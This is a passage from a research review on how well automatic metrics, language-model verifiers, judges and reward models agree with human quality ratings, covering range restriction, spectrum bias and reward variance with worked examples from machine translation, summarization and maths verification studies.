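The last column applies the range-restriction formula, assuming that removing the outliers cut the spread of human scores to 35% of its original value. The 35% was chosen to fit BLEU, so the BLEU row can't test the formula. But the same figure predicts the correlations for the next four metrics to within about 0.03. Their decline seems to come only from the narrower range of human scores, with the metrics' errors the same size as before.

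With the outliers included, YiSi-2 looked only slightly worse than BLEU. Without them, its correlation fell to zero. The narrower range alone should have left it at about 0.65, and with 20 systems chance would very rarely reduce that to zero. As far as these data show, YiSi-2 could only distinguish one terrible system from the rest.

An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is on the other systems. On Gujarati–English, removing one outlier raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97 and YiSi-2's from −0.57 to 0.82. Most metrics had scored this bad system too highly. Removing it narrowed the range of quality, which should have lowered the correlations, so the rise must come from the metrics' unusually large errors on that system.

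It isn't obvious which of the two BLEU figures to trust. The 0.97 is the better guide for comparing the ten ordinary systems. But BLEU did misjudge the eleventh, and a developer who wants a metric to catch failures needs to know that. Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before calculating a correlation, but they concede that the figure without outliers isn't ideal on its own in cases like this.

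### Comparing two systems at a time

Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats an old one, not how 22 systems rank. Mathur and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on 1,362 pairs of systems from the 2019 competition.

When two systems differed by less than 3 BLEU points and the difference was statistically significant, people saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Most published papers at the time claimed improvements of 1 or 2 points. When the gap was between 3 and 5 points, people still saw no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. In half of the pairs with no significant difference in BLEU, people did prefer one of the systems.

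The newer metrics ESIM and YiSi-1 made fewer mistakes, as did chrF. But more than half of each metric's mistakes were shared by all five reference-based metrics. Agreement among several metrics is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when two systems are close in quality.

In *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) compared pairs of systems to defend their own metric, COMET, against the 2019 finding. COMET is a family of metrics developed by Unbabel, a translation company, and trained on past human ratings. The team checked how well metrics ordered the five best systems for each language pair in the 2019 data. BLEU's average Kendall correlation was 0.387, which corresponds to ordering about 69% of system pairs correctly. The best COMET version's was 0.653, or about 83% of pairs.

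So a better metric can rank the top systems much more accurately than BLEU does, although these are a company's results for its own product. The results are also noisy: BLEU's correlations had a standard deviation of 0.366 across language pairs, close to the roughly 0.41 expected from ranking five systems at random. Rei and colleagues didn't report the same test for the five worst systems, so we can't tell from this result whether the best systems are especially hard to rank.

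One of their COMET versions did well on single sentences but less well at ranking systems. They had trained it only on pairs of translations whose human ratings differed by more than 25 points, and they suspect that it never learned to distinguish translations of similar quality. The official sentence-level test in 2019 also left out pairs whose ratings differed by 25 points or less. For English–German, Ma and colleagues kept 99,840 of 347,109 pairs. A metric trained and tested only on the remaining pairs could look good without being able to tell similar translations apart.

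### The same argument in summarization

In 2019 Maxime Peyrard made a similar claim about summarization metrics. He had no human ratings for most of the summaries he studied, so he measured how much the metrics agreed with one another. He concluded that they disagree strongly about high-scoring summaries. If two metrics rank the same good summaries differently, at least one must be wrong, and a developer wouldn't know which.

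Peyrard had compared all summaries with the top-scoring ones alone, which cover a much smaller part of the scale. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) thought he had confused high scores with a narrow range of scores. In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, they repeated his comparison and added the one he had left out, taking the bottom and middle of the scale separately as well.

They used two collections of news articles, one from the TAC summarization competitions of 2008 and 2009 and the other from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each article, an algorithm assembled several hundred summaries from the article's own sentences to cover the whole range from bad to good. They scored every summary with six metrics, averaged each summary's scores, and divided each article's range of averages into three parts of equal width.

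On the TAC articles, the Kendall correlation between two of the newer metrics, BERTScore and MoverScore, was 0.66 over the full range, but only 0.30 in the bottom third, 0.40 in the middle third and 0.33 in the top third. Someone who saw only the figures for the full range and the top third would conclude, as Peyrard did, that the metrics agree much less on good summaries.

The six metrics form 15 pairs. On the TAC articles, 14 of these pairs agreed least in the bottom third (one tied with the middle third), which is the reverse of Peyrard's claim. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, eight pairs agreed least in the top third and the other seven in the bottom third. These results give little evidence of a general problem with good summaries.

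In another argument, Peyrard took the summaries that at least one metric scored higher than a given summary, and calculated what share of them every metric scored higher. This share falls as the given summary gets better, which looks like growing disagreement between the metrics. Bhandari and colleagues objected that the share would fall anyway, because fewer summaries are left that could beat a good one on every metric. Even if six metrics gave random scores, the share would fall from 53% for a summary that beats a tenth of the others on each metric to less than 2% for one that beats half of them, which supports their objection.

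Bhandari and colleagues sorted summaries by the average of the same metrics whose agreement they then measured. Within a narrow band of averages, a summary that scores high on one metric has to score low on another, so some of the disagreement comes from the sorting itself. But they counted only statistically significant correlations, which leaves out many near zero and probably makes agreement look higher than it was.

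The bigger limitation is that this measures only agreement between metrics. Two metrics that both reward long summaries would agree without being right, and Mathur and colleagues had already found that translation metrics made the same mistakes as each other. Bhandari and colleagues showed that Peyrard's evidence didn't support his conclusion, but they couldn't show how well any metric matches human judgment of summaries, so they called for more human ratings.

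### Were the human ratings good enough?

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) found that the human ratings, which participants in the translation dispute had taken as given, were part of the problem.

Professional translators re-rated translations from WMT's 2020 competition using MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). They marked every error in a passage. A major error usually added 5 points to the score and a minor one added 1, so lower scores are better. Three translators rated each segment (typically a sentence). The official English–German ratings had come from a mix of researchers and translators, who produced about one usable rating for every two segments.

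The English–German set included seven machine systems, most of them top performers. The metrics' average Pearson correlation was 0.54 with the official ratings and 0.88 with the professional ratings. On Chinese–English, the average rose from 0.32 to 0.55. The systems and the metrics' scores were the same in both comparisons, so neither the systems' quality nor their similarity in quality can explain the gain.

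In the published English–German scores for seven systems, the official and professional ratings agree on which system is better in only 14 of the 21 pairs. Freitag and colleagues found that most of the automatic metrics matched the professional ratings better than the official human ratings did. When systems are close in quality, an accurate metric can correlate poorly with human ratings because the ratings are wrong.

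This also helps explain the 2019 results, though only indirectly, since the professionals rated a later year's systems. Ranking systems that are closer in quality also takes more labels. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reproducing the full ranking reasonably well would take 951 professional ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English, where the best systems were less clearly separated.

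The same study's English–German set also included three human translations, and the professionals rated all three above every machine system. Adding two of them to the comparison lowered the average Kendall correlation from 0.64 to 0.12, even though it widened the range of quality, which should have raised the correlation. On Chinese–English, adding one human translation lowered it from 0.44 to 0.16.

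Here the metrics did fail on the best outputs, and a narrow range can't be the reason. But the best outputs were also the only ones written by people, so the failure might have more to do with human style than with high quality. One of the two human translations added to the English–German comparison was a paraphrase meant to depart as far as possible from the usual wording. The official raters put it last of the ten, while the professionals put it third. A metric that rewards familiar wording would also rank it too low, and would presumably do the same to an unusually free machine translation.

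### High-quality translations of one sentence

A large share of the translations in WMT's 2022 and 2023 data had no errors. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) asked whether metrics could still rank them. They compared individual translations rather than systems, which gave them thousands of data points instead of a dozen.

They counted a translation as high quality if professional annotators had found no major errors in it. For each source text, they calculated the Spearman correlation between a metric's scores and the professional scores across the different systems' translations, then averaged over source texts. They did this for source texts in general and for those that every system had translated well. The second group was smaller, so to make the comparison fair, they drew ten random samples of the same size from the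 full data.

The table shows results for four metrics on the 2023 data. COMET and MetricX-23 are trained to predict a quality score. MaTESe is trained to mark errors, and GEMBA-MQM is a language-model judge that prompts GPT-4 to do the same. In each cell, the first number is for translations in general and the second is for high-quality ones.

| Metric | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English |
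|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.461 → 0.202 | 0.383 → 0.167 | 0.315 → 0.183 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.450 → 0.301 | 0.357 → 0.171 | 0.339 → 0.202 |
| MaTESe | 0.341 → 0.254 | 0.353 → 0.266 | 0.322 → 0.216 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.462 → 0.368 | 0.420 → 0.227 | 0.423 → 0.264 |

Every correlation in the table falls, and sample size doesn't explain the drop. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of scores may explain it. High-quality translations all score between −5 and 0, and many are tied.

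If two metrics start with the same correlation and their errors stay the same size, a narrower range of quality should lower both correlations equally. On English–German, COMET and MetricX-23 start with Pearson correlations of 0.513 and 0.512, but COMET falls to 0.266 and MetricX-23 only to 0.371. This suggests that COMET has some difficulty with good translations beyond the effect of the narrower range. On Hebrew–English and Chinese–English, though, the two metrics fall by similar amounts. The English–German data consisted of whole paragraphs, which may help explain why the results for that pair differ.

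MaTESe is a clearer exception. On Hebrew–English it starts level with MetricX-23 and ends well above it. Ties could explain this, because a metric that adds up errors will often give two good translations exactly the same score, as the annotators do, whereas a metric that produces a decimal number will nearly always rank one above the other for no good reason. On the 2022 English–German data, a reference-free version of MaTESe didn't fall, going from 0.314 to 0.316.

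Narrowness probably explains a good part of the decline, and ties explain some of the differences between metrics. We don't know how much remains unexplained, because Agrawal and colleagues had no equally narrow band of bad translations for comparison. Peyrard's argument failed because it lacked the same comparison. The source texts also differ. A text that every system translated without a major error was probably easy, and metrics may behave differently on easy texts whatever the quality of the translation.

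Agrawal and colleagues also tested, without using rankings, whether metrics would give a perfect or nearly perfect score to translations in which the annotators had found no errors. Nine of the 15 metrics didn't. This is less serious than it sounds, because some metrics never use the top of their scale. Among the metrics that do, MetricX-23 and the smaller version of xCOMET gave lower scores to many error-free translations, while MaTESe gave top scores to many flawed ones.

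### Language-model judges and whole systems

GEMBA-MQM ranked high-quality English–German translations better than any other metric tested, and in every language pair it had the best balance between finding perfect translations and rejecting flawed ones. But it often found no errors in GPT-4's translations where people had found some. Since GEMBA-MQM runs on GPT-4, Agrawal and colleagues suspect that it is biased towards GPT-4's output.

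When a judge compares whole systems, this sort of bias matters far more if the systems are similar in quality. In the professional ratings from Freitag and colleagues, the best of the seven English–German machine systems averaged 2.02 error points per segment and the worst 2.99, but the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking was only about 0.09 points. A minor error usually adds one point, so a judge that overlooked one minor error in every ten segments from a single system would move that system past the one ranked just above it about half the time.

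The same judge would still place the best system above the worst, so its correlation with human ratings would remain high across a wide range of systems, and nobody would notice the bias. But the bias could decide the ranking when the systems are of similar quality.

A low correlation among close systems can therefore have different causes. The judge's random errors may be large compared with the gaps between systems, in which case grading more outputs will help. The human labels may be too noisy, in which case the judge may be fine. Or the judge may be biased towards one system, and grading more outputs won't correct its ranking.

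More recent work on language-model judges fits the view that similarity in quality between systems is at least a large part of the problem. The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues tested on long research reports agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other, and both rates rose when only clearly different systems were compared. Its low agreement on the full set therefore mostly reflected how hard the task was, but it also had trouble with Elicit, which similarity in quality doesn't explain.

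WMT's organisers have since made this human comparison easier with a second set of human judgments, which Lavie and colleagues describe. Researchers can use it to test an annotator alongside the metrics. If both struggle to rank the leading systems, the systems are probably too close in quality, but if only the metrics struggle, the problem is with the metrics.

Even this wouldn't show whether strong systems are harder to rank than weak ones. For that, researchers would need professional ratings of a group of weak systems that are as close to each other in quality as the leaders are, with enough systems in each group that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the studies from 2019 to 2024 had both. Ratings of weak systems are harder to get because competitions and developers prefer to spend their labelling budgets on the best systems.

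## Does a grader make different errors on strong and weak models' outputs?

Language-model verifiers miss a much larger share of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak model's, even when both models work on the same problems. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that one verifier rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. These percentages are true negative rates (TNRs), which count only wrong solutions, so a difference in how often the two models are correct can't produce the gap.

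### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model generated solutions and verified the solutions from all the models. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 maths problems (from school to olympiad level), 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college subjects, and 901 problems in verbal and scientific reasoning. Every problem had a known answer, which the verifiers didn't see. A verifier read the problem and a solution, wrote out its reasoning, and judged the solution correct or incorrect.

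Strong models mostly fail on hard problems, while weak models also fail on easy ones, so a simple comparison of true negative rates (TNRs) would confuse the generator's effect with the problem's. The team therefore sampled 64 solutions to each problem from each model and compared TNRs only on problems that every model got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong solution per problem from each generator, so that all generators counted equally, and averaged over eight draws. They compared true positive rates (TPRs) in the same way, on problems that every model got right at least once.

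As the generators got stronger, TNR fell substantially in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier. The figures of 68% and 17% are for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B checking maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B respectively. TPR was mostly above 70% and rose towards 100% with stronger generators, so verifiers were more likely to accept a strong model's solution whether or not it was right. The trend also held for a much larger verifier, with 235 billion parameters, and for other verification prompts. Two verifiers that reason at length before deciding showed it too, though apparently more weakly.

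There are two reasons to be careful with the size of the fall. First, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks and found that verification helps less the more the verifier's own solutions resemble those of the model it checks. This resemblance may explain some of the drop to 17%, but it can't explain the general trend, which also appeared with verifiers from other companies.

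The other reason is that answer keys contain mistakes. If a key is wrong, a strong model that solves the problem correctly gets marked wrong, and so does a verifier that accepts its solution. Problems that every model "fails" at least once probably have wrong keys more often than other problems do. But wrong keys can't fully explain the low TNR either. If Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of correct solutions and would reject 68% of Qwen3-32B's real mistakes, about 81% of the solutions marked wrong would have to be correct for the measured TNR to fall to 0.17.

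### Why strong models' mistakes are harder to spot

Zhou and colleagues think this happens because weak and strong models make different kinds of mistakes. In the examples they read closely, weak models contradicted themselves or made other errors that were easy to see. Strong models might overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from that mistake, which produced a coherent solution with a wrong answer.

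To test this on a larger scale, they had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for three kinds of surface error: self-contradiction, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and a missing final answer. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its wrong solutions contained such an error.

This fits the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini is also a language model. If language models have more trouble spotting strong models' mistakes, it would report fewer of them even if strong and weak models made mistakes at the same rate. A missing final answer is easy to check, so this problem mostly affects the other two kinds of mistake. A more direct test would take wrong solutions from a single generator and compare how often verifiers reject those with surface errors and those without.

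Lu and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, though they use it to explain why some models gain little from checking their own work. They searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that checks its work as it goes has already removed many of the mistakes that a second check would catch, so the remaining mistakes should be harder for any verifier to detect. This probably isn't the main reason for Zhou and colleagues' result, because they ran Qwen3 with extended reasoning switched off, but it could matter a great deal for newer models that reason at length by default.

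### Problem difficulty and the verifier's own ability

Problem difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues measured by the average success rate of all 15 models, has a separate effect. On harder problems, verifiers rejected a larger share of correct solutions, so TPR fell, but TNR showed no clear trend.

TPR falls because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. If a verifier gets a hard problem wrong, it will reject a correct solution because the answers differ. Of GPT-4o's wrong rejections on hard problems, 39.1% contained a mistake in its own working.

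On some hard problems with three answer options, verifiers even did worse than chance. This can happen if a verifier always chooses a wrong option and rejects any answer that differs from its own. It then rejects every correct answer, so its TPR is zero. Because there are two wrong options, it accepts a wrong answer about half the time, so its TNR is about 0.5. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

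A grader's error rates depend on both the questions and the models that answered them. If a team validates a verifier on strong models' answers to very hard questions, both rates may come out low, and the team can't tell from those answers alone how much of the problem would disappear on easier questions.

A more capable verifier helps in some cases. Across all problems, models that solved more also verified better. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between a model's success rate at solving them and its balanced accuracy as a verifier was above 0.9. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 however capable the verifier was. On the easiest ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1, so being able to solve a problem evidently isn't enough to spot a subtle mistake in another model's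 solution.

A better verifier helps least with strong generators. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers, and found that both had lower true negative rates on stronger generators' outputs and that the gap between the two verifiers narrowed.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison with models released in 2026. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested more recent judges, but on a fixed set of responses. On one set of deliberately tricky comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% for a Qwen3 judge with 1.7 billion parameters to 68% for one with 32 billion. On a broader set, the smaller judge scored 78% and the larger 77%. Successive releases of MiniMax M2 brought no statistically significant improvement on any of the datasets. Newer judges may therefore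 not improve enough to catch the subtler errors of newer generators, but we don't know how well the best current judges grade outputs from the best current models.

### What the two error rates do to a comparison

Suppose a team uses Qwen2.5-72B to compare a weaker model that is right 50% of the time with a stronger one that is right 60% of the time. This example uses the two TNRs from Zhou and colleagues and assumes a TPR of 0.95 for both models.

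| Per 100 answers | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 60 |
| Correct answers that the verifier accepts | 47.5 | 57 |
| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | 16 | 33.2 |
| Total accepted | 63.5 | 90.2 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 75% | 63% |

The stronger model scores about 90% and the weaker one about 64%, so a true gap of 10 points looks like 27. If the TNR were 0.68 for both models, the measured gap would be about 6 points. In either case, the team would pick the better model but badly misjudge the size of its lead.

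The inflated score also makes improvement harder to see. If the stronger model went from 60% correct to 80%, its score would rise by only 2.4 points. If it got every answer wrong, it would still score 83%, about the same as a weaker model that got 81% right.

These figures are illustrative. The TPR is an assumption, and the TNRs might differ on an ordinary benchmark because they come from problems that each of the 15 models failed at least once.

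The last row of the table matters when developers use a verifier to filter answers rather than to score models. The weaker model's accepted answers are more often correct than the stronger model's. Lu and colleagues define the verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Here it is 25 points for the weaker model and 3 for the stronger one. Zhou and colleagues also saw filtering help a weaker model more in practice. On a set of 181 fairly easy maths problems, Google's Gemma2-27B beat the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the lead fell to 2.5 points.

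So the same weakness exaggerates a strong model's lead when the verifier keeps score and reduces it when the verifier filters answers.

### Validating on the wrong models

A team that validates this verifier only on the weaker model would measure a TNR of 0.68 and expect the verifier to catch about two thirds of a frontier model's mistakes. In the example, it catches about a sixth. If the team used the measured error rates to correct the stronger model's score, by a method that a later section covers, the estimate would rise from 90% to 92%, further from the true score of 60%.

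This kind of validation set is still common. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared 37 models as judges on eight small datasets with 534 items in all. In the seven datasets that consist of model outputs, no more than three models wrote the answers, and some of those models were small. The 68 answers in the dataset on factual truth all came from Phi-4 mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. A high score there would be weak evidence that a judge can catch false statements from GPT-5. (The judges could compare each answer with a reference, which should make even well-written falsehoods easier to catch.)

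A team that validates only on the stronger model would make the opposite mistake. It would measure a TNR of 0.17 and a balanced accuracy of 0.56, barely better than chance, and would reasonably discard the verifier, even though it catches two thirds of a small model's mistakes. If the team corrected the weaker model's score using the verifier's error rates on the stronger model, it would get a negative share of correct answers, which would at least alert the team that something was wrong.

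David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described this problem in medicine in 1978. They pointed out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a diagnostic test can look excellent in a study and do poorly in practice because the study included the wrong range of patients. One example was a blood test for a protein called carcinoembryonic antigen. Early studies of patients with advanced disease suggested that the test detected nearly all bowel cancers, but it missed many early tumours, which are the ones doctors most want to find.

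Medical researchers now call this spectrum bias. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it detects, which corresponds to a grader's TNR if we treat a wrong answer as the illness. A weak model's blunders are like advanced tumours, and a strong model's coherent but wrong solutions are like early ones. Like TNR, sensitivity stays the same if only the number of ill people changes, but it changes if their illness is also milder or harder to detect.

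Spectrum bias also affects the healthy group. A study that compares cancer patients with healthy young volunteers will produce few false alarms, but in a clinic many people without cancer have another illness that may trigger the test. For a grader, the equivalent of such a patient is a correct answer that looks wrong, perhaps because it uses an unusual method or has the broken formatting of an early checkpoint.

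### When the judge has the right answer in front of it

Zhou and colleagues' verifiers had no answer key. A judge with a key doesn't need to follow the reasoning, so the generator's strength might matter much less.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this easier kind of grading on 400 trivia questions. The nine models that answered them were GPT-4 Turbo and the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. (A base model has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained further to act as an assistant.) Thirteen judges marked the answers, eleven of them language models and two simple text-matching rules. The judges had the accepted answers to each question, and the task was clear enough that people grading the answers almost always agreed with one another.

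The table shows how many percentage points each of four judges added to or took from the human score.

| Model that answered | Human score | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 56.0 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +13.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 56.5 | +2.5 | +7.5 | +18.3 | −15.5 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 60.8 | −4.3 | +1.8 | +11.3 | −5.0 |
| Llama 2 7B base | 62.5 | −2.0 | +1.8 | +10.0 | +17.3 |
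| Mistral 7B base | 71.8 | −2.0 | +1.8 | +8.5 | +12.3 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 72.3 | +0.8 | +3.5 | +10.3 | −3.8 |
| Llama 2 13B base | 72.8 | −1.3 | +2.8 | +8.0 | +14.3 |
| Llama 2 70B base | 83.8 | −1.3 | +2.8 | +6.8 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | −1.5 | +1.3 | +4.8 | −11.0 |

Mistral 7B, a lenient judge, overrated the weaker models by more points than it overrated GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 Turbo gave only 34 wrong answers, so even a judge that accepted everything could have added only 8.5 points to its score. Measured as a share of wrong answers accepted, the pattern reverses, in line with what Zhou and colleagues found. Mistral 7B must have accepted at least 19 of GPT-4 Turbo's 34 wrong answers (56%), while its score for Llama 2 7B chat requires it to have accepted at least 52 of 176 (30%). Two other lenient judges, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B, show the same pattern.

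These shares are minimums, because any correct answers a judge marked wrong would have hidden some of the wrong answers it marked correct. The true shares could therefore be closer together, and 34 answers is a small number. Still, the direction of the difference matches what Zhou and colleagues found, even though the judges here could see the accepted answers.

The better judges had small errors for most models, and GPT-4 Turbo didn't favour its own answers. But the errors depended on more than a model's strength. Llama 2 7B chat and Llama 2 13B chat had almost the same human score, yet Llama 3 70B overrated the first by 1 point and the second by 7.5. (Thakur and colleagues say that the best judges came within 5 points of the human scores, but the 7.5-point error in their full results contradicts this.) Gemma 2B overrated all four base models and underrated four of the five others, so it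 seems to have responded to how the answers were written. A team that had validated either judge on one of these models could have been badly wrong about another of similar quality.

Most of the judges ranked the nine models fairly well. Mistral 7B's ranking of them had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, because its errors mostly shrank as the models got better and so rarely changed the order. The judges had more trouble ordering the poorer models than the better ones, which may again be because the poorer models were closer in quality. The four poorest had human scores within 6.5 points of each other, while the best two were nearly 8 points apart.

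Thakur and colleagues also sorted one weak model's wrong answers by type, which gives more direct evidence that a grader's TNR depends on the kind of mistake. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as a king's name without his number. At those rates, its TNR would be about 0.92 on a model that made nine in ten of its mistakes in the first way and the rest in the second, but 0.66 on a model with an even split.

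### From strong outputs to weak ones

No published experiment seems to have validated a grader on strong models' outputs alone and then checked the result against gold labels for weak models' outputs. Zhou and colleagues come close by reporting a separate true negative rate (TNR) for each generator. Their results suggest that validating a prompted verifier on strong models' outputs will underestimate how well it catches ordinary mistakes by competent small models.

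The result can be different for judges trained for the job. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, trained judges on outputs from one group of generators and tested them on outputs from another. On olympiad-style maths problems, the four weak generators were right 17–26% of the time and the five strong ones 42–50%. Each judge saw one correct and one incorrect solution from the same generator and had to pick the correct one, regardless of order. The team tested nine combinations of three judge models and three training methods.

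All nine judges trained on weak generators did worse on outputs from strong ones. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong generators also did worse on outputs from weak ones, although weak models' mistakes should be easier to spot. The drop was generally smaller for the judges trained on strong generators.

A simple explanation is that two things lower a judge's accuracy. A judge loses f points when outputs are unfamiliar and d points when they come from strong models, whose mistakes are subtler. Moving from weak to strong outputs therefore loses f + d points, while moving from strong to weak loses f − d. If f is larger than d, both moves lower accuracy, but the move to strong outputs lowers it more, as Singh and colleagues found. For a prompted judge with no special training, f may be small, and weak outputs would then simply be easier to judge.

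A trained judge's accuracy on strong models' outputs may therefore overstate its accuracy on weak models' outputs. The practical effect was modest in this study, because judges trained on strong models' outputs graded weak models' outputs about as accurately as judges trained on weak models' outputs, and sometimes more accurately. Training on strong models' outputs instead of weak ones raised accuracy on strong models' outputs by up to 7.6 points.

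All of this concerns weak models that understand the question and attempt an answer. The small phone model and the early checkpoint from the opening example may instead stop mid-sentence, repeat themselves, answer a different question or switch into the wrong language. Strong models rarely fail in these ways, so a sample of their outputs may contain no such failures. The team would then learn nothing about how the grader handles them, however many outputs they labelled.

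To test whether judges reject obviously bad answers, Thakur and colleagues had them grade the same useless reply to every question. Most judges rejected a reply that repeated the question, but some accepted many replies that consisted only of the word "Yes" or "Sure". Llama 2 70B was one of the worst, although its agreement with people on real answers was fairly high. Thakur and colleagues suspect, but haven't confirmed, that a judge given an irrelevant reply may instead mark one of the accepted answers in its prompt, and so call the reply correct. In the sorted answers from the weak model, GPT-4 Turbo also accepted most of a very small group that included replies such as an apology for not knowing the answer.

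Errors like these can skew a comparison between models. If a small model gives an irrelevant reply to 10% of questions and the judge accepts half of those replies, the model's score rises by 5 points. Validating the judge on a strong model's outputs would not have revealed this problem.

Trivia questions with one-word replies are a narrow test, and the worst judge tested is now several generations old. There seem to be no comparable tests of judges on truncated, incoherent or wrong-language answers. Researchers sometimes remove such answers before grading. Lu and colleagues, for example, discarded every solution that didn't put its final answer in the required box. That is sensible for studying reasoning mistakes, but it removes many of the truncated and incoherent solutions, which are more likely to come from weak models.

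## How well do reward models judge outputs from models they were not validated on?

Reward models usually judge unfamiliar outputs less accurately than outputs like those they were trained on. In published tests, the drop in accuracy ranges from zero to about 16 percentage points. Even a reward model that ranks a model's outputs perfectly can be a poor choice for training that model, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

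Developers normally report a reward model's pairwise accuracy, which is how often it scores the response people preferred above the other response to the same prompt.

This figure can't be interpreted without knowing how much the paired outputs differ in quality, because benchmarks with different pairs can give very different figures for the same reward model. If a reward model's random errors are as large as those of the judge in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, it will correctly order 97% of pairs whose true quality differs by 4 points, 83% of pairs that differ by 2 points, and 59% of pairs that differ by half a point.

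In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as the probability that a reward model ranks two outputs in the same order as the gold labels, for pairs drawn from a given distribution. They warn that benchmarks often use the wrong distribution. During training, a reward model scores only on-policy outputs, which come from the model being trained (the policy). Benchmark pairs come from other models and usually answer other prompts, so accuracy on them can be misleading.

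### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, as the policy. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They then trained five reward models on pairs of responses that ArmoRM had labelled. The five differed only in what share of the pairs came from the policy and what share came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by many models.

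| Share of training prompts with the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |

Of the five reward models, the one trained on none of the policy's outputs ranks first on UltraFeedback pairs, and the one trained only on those outputs ranks last. The two swap places on the policy's own outputs, so a developer who chose by the UltraFeedback results would pick the worst of the five for this policy.

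The reward model in the bottom row scores 17.5 points lower when it judges the policy's outputs. Part of this drop is probably a range effect, since two responses from one small model tend to be closer in quality than two from different models. But all five reward models judged the same policy outputs, so the closeness of those pairs can't explain why one scored 66.0% and another 58.7%. This gap suggests that about 7 of the 17.5 points come from unfamiliarity with the policy's outputs and the rest from harder pairs.

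### Reward variance

The last column of the table shows reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled responses.

Reinforcement learning makes a policy more likely to produce responses that score above its average and less likely to produce those that score below, and the effect is stronger the further a score is from the average. If a reward model gives four responses 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 and 7.04, it may have ordered them perfectly, but the policy will hardly change. Multiplying every score by ten would increase the variance a hundredfold without adding any information, so Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

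They prove that, however accurate the reward model is, the training time needed to raise average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times lower, this lower bound is ten times higher.

It follows that a reward model can suit one policy and fail another. In the proof, there are two excellent responses, A and B. One reward model gives A a high score and everything else the same low score, and another does this for B. A policy that sometimes writes A but practically never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model and almost nothing from the second. For a policy that sometimes writes B but practically never A, it is the other way round, even if the two policies start out equally good. (This proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response.)

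To test the effect of variance, Razin and colleagues compressed the gold scores without changing their order. This produced a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of only 0.111, which improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the gold scores.

After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's gain in gold score. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. These negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because they cover only six reward models, one of which the researchers had deliberately made perfectly accurate but unhelpful. Among the other five, accuracy on the policy's own outputs and reward variance fall together, as the table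 shows, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. An average of accuracy and variance correlated with the gain at 0.94, more strongly than either did alone.

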